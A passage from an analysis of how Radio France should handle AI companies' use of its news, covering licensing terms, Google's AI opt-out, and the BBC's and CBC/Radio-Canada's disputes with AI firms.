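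What Radio France charges also affects other media. If AI companies could get its news for free, they would have less reason to buy similar reporting from AFP or a newspaper. France's private radio stations already accuse Radio France of taking too much of their market. In September their association wanted to cap its annual advertising income at €52 million, €10 million above the limit at the time, while the government planned to allow €75 million, according to Satellifacts' *Alliance de la radio* (2026). The government has since raised the cap by decree, and Burnod (2026) reported in *Alliance de la radio* that the association was expected to challenge the decree in court. Burnod (2026) also reported in *EXCLU* that the association is seeking fair payment for radio in language models and in the AI tools that advertisers use. That would be harder to obtain if state-funded news were free.

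Withdrawal also hurts the public, because Google will answer the question anyway. BDM's *AI Overviews* (2026) described a test of 25,000 searches on Google France by a company called The Black Room. The summaries cited Wikipedia more often than all French press titles combined, and celebrity and women's magazines dominated the press citations. The result depends heavily on which searches the company chose, and Wikipedia is often a good source. But the test gives some reason to doubt that another serious newsroom will automatically take Radio France's place.

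The loss would probably be small for a presidential election, which dozens of French newsrooms cover, but it would be larger for a flooded road or a closed maternity ward that only a local ici station had reported. Because Google's opt-out covers a whole domain, Radio France cannot withhold a satirical column while keeping a flood warning available. Digiday's *Google’s AI opt-out leaves publishers with a choice they can’t safely use* reported a related complaint from the publisher Chris Dicker that publishers cannot accept AI Overviews and refuse AI Mode.

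On balance, Radio France has good reason to refuse unconditional free use, but a permanent refusal would fit poorly with its mission. It could instead license its news on condition that assistants name the station, link to the programme, apply corrections quickly and report how they use the material. The price matters less to Radio France than to AFP because Radio France receives more than €600 million a year in public funding. A hypothetical €2 million from an AI company would add about 0.3%. Radio France could give up some of that money in exchange for better conditions, although charging nothing would hurt other French media. However, an AI company may prefer to do without Radio France, particularly if it thinks it can lawfully use the same facts from elsewhere.

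### The BBC and CBC/Radio-Canada

Among SPUR's other public broadcasters, the BBC has taken a similar but more confrontational approach. It blocked OpenAI's crawler in 2023, saying that the unlicensed use of its content to train AI was not in the public interest. In June 2025 it threatened to sue Perplexity, which it accused of reproducing its journalism word for word, and demanded that the company stop, delete its BBC material and offer compensation. Perplexity called the claims "manipulative and opportunistic". The BBC also has long experience of charging for publicly funded work through its commercial arm, BBC Studios, which sells programmes abroad and returns money to the broadcaster.

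CBC/Radio-Canada sued OpenAI in Ontario in November 2024, together with Canadian newspaper publishers and the country's main news agency. They accuse OpenAI of copying their journalism to train its models, and want damages and a court order to stop it. A year later the court ruled that it could hear the case, rejecting OpenAI's argument that it belonged in the United States.

Radio France has no publicly known lawsuit against an AI company. Blocking crawlers and withdrawing from Google's summaries are much cheaper than going to court, but they only limit future use. If AI companies have already trained their models on Radio France's work, neither measure will make them pay for it.
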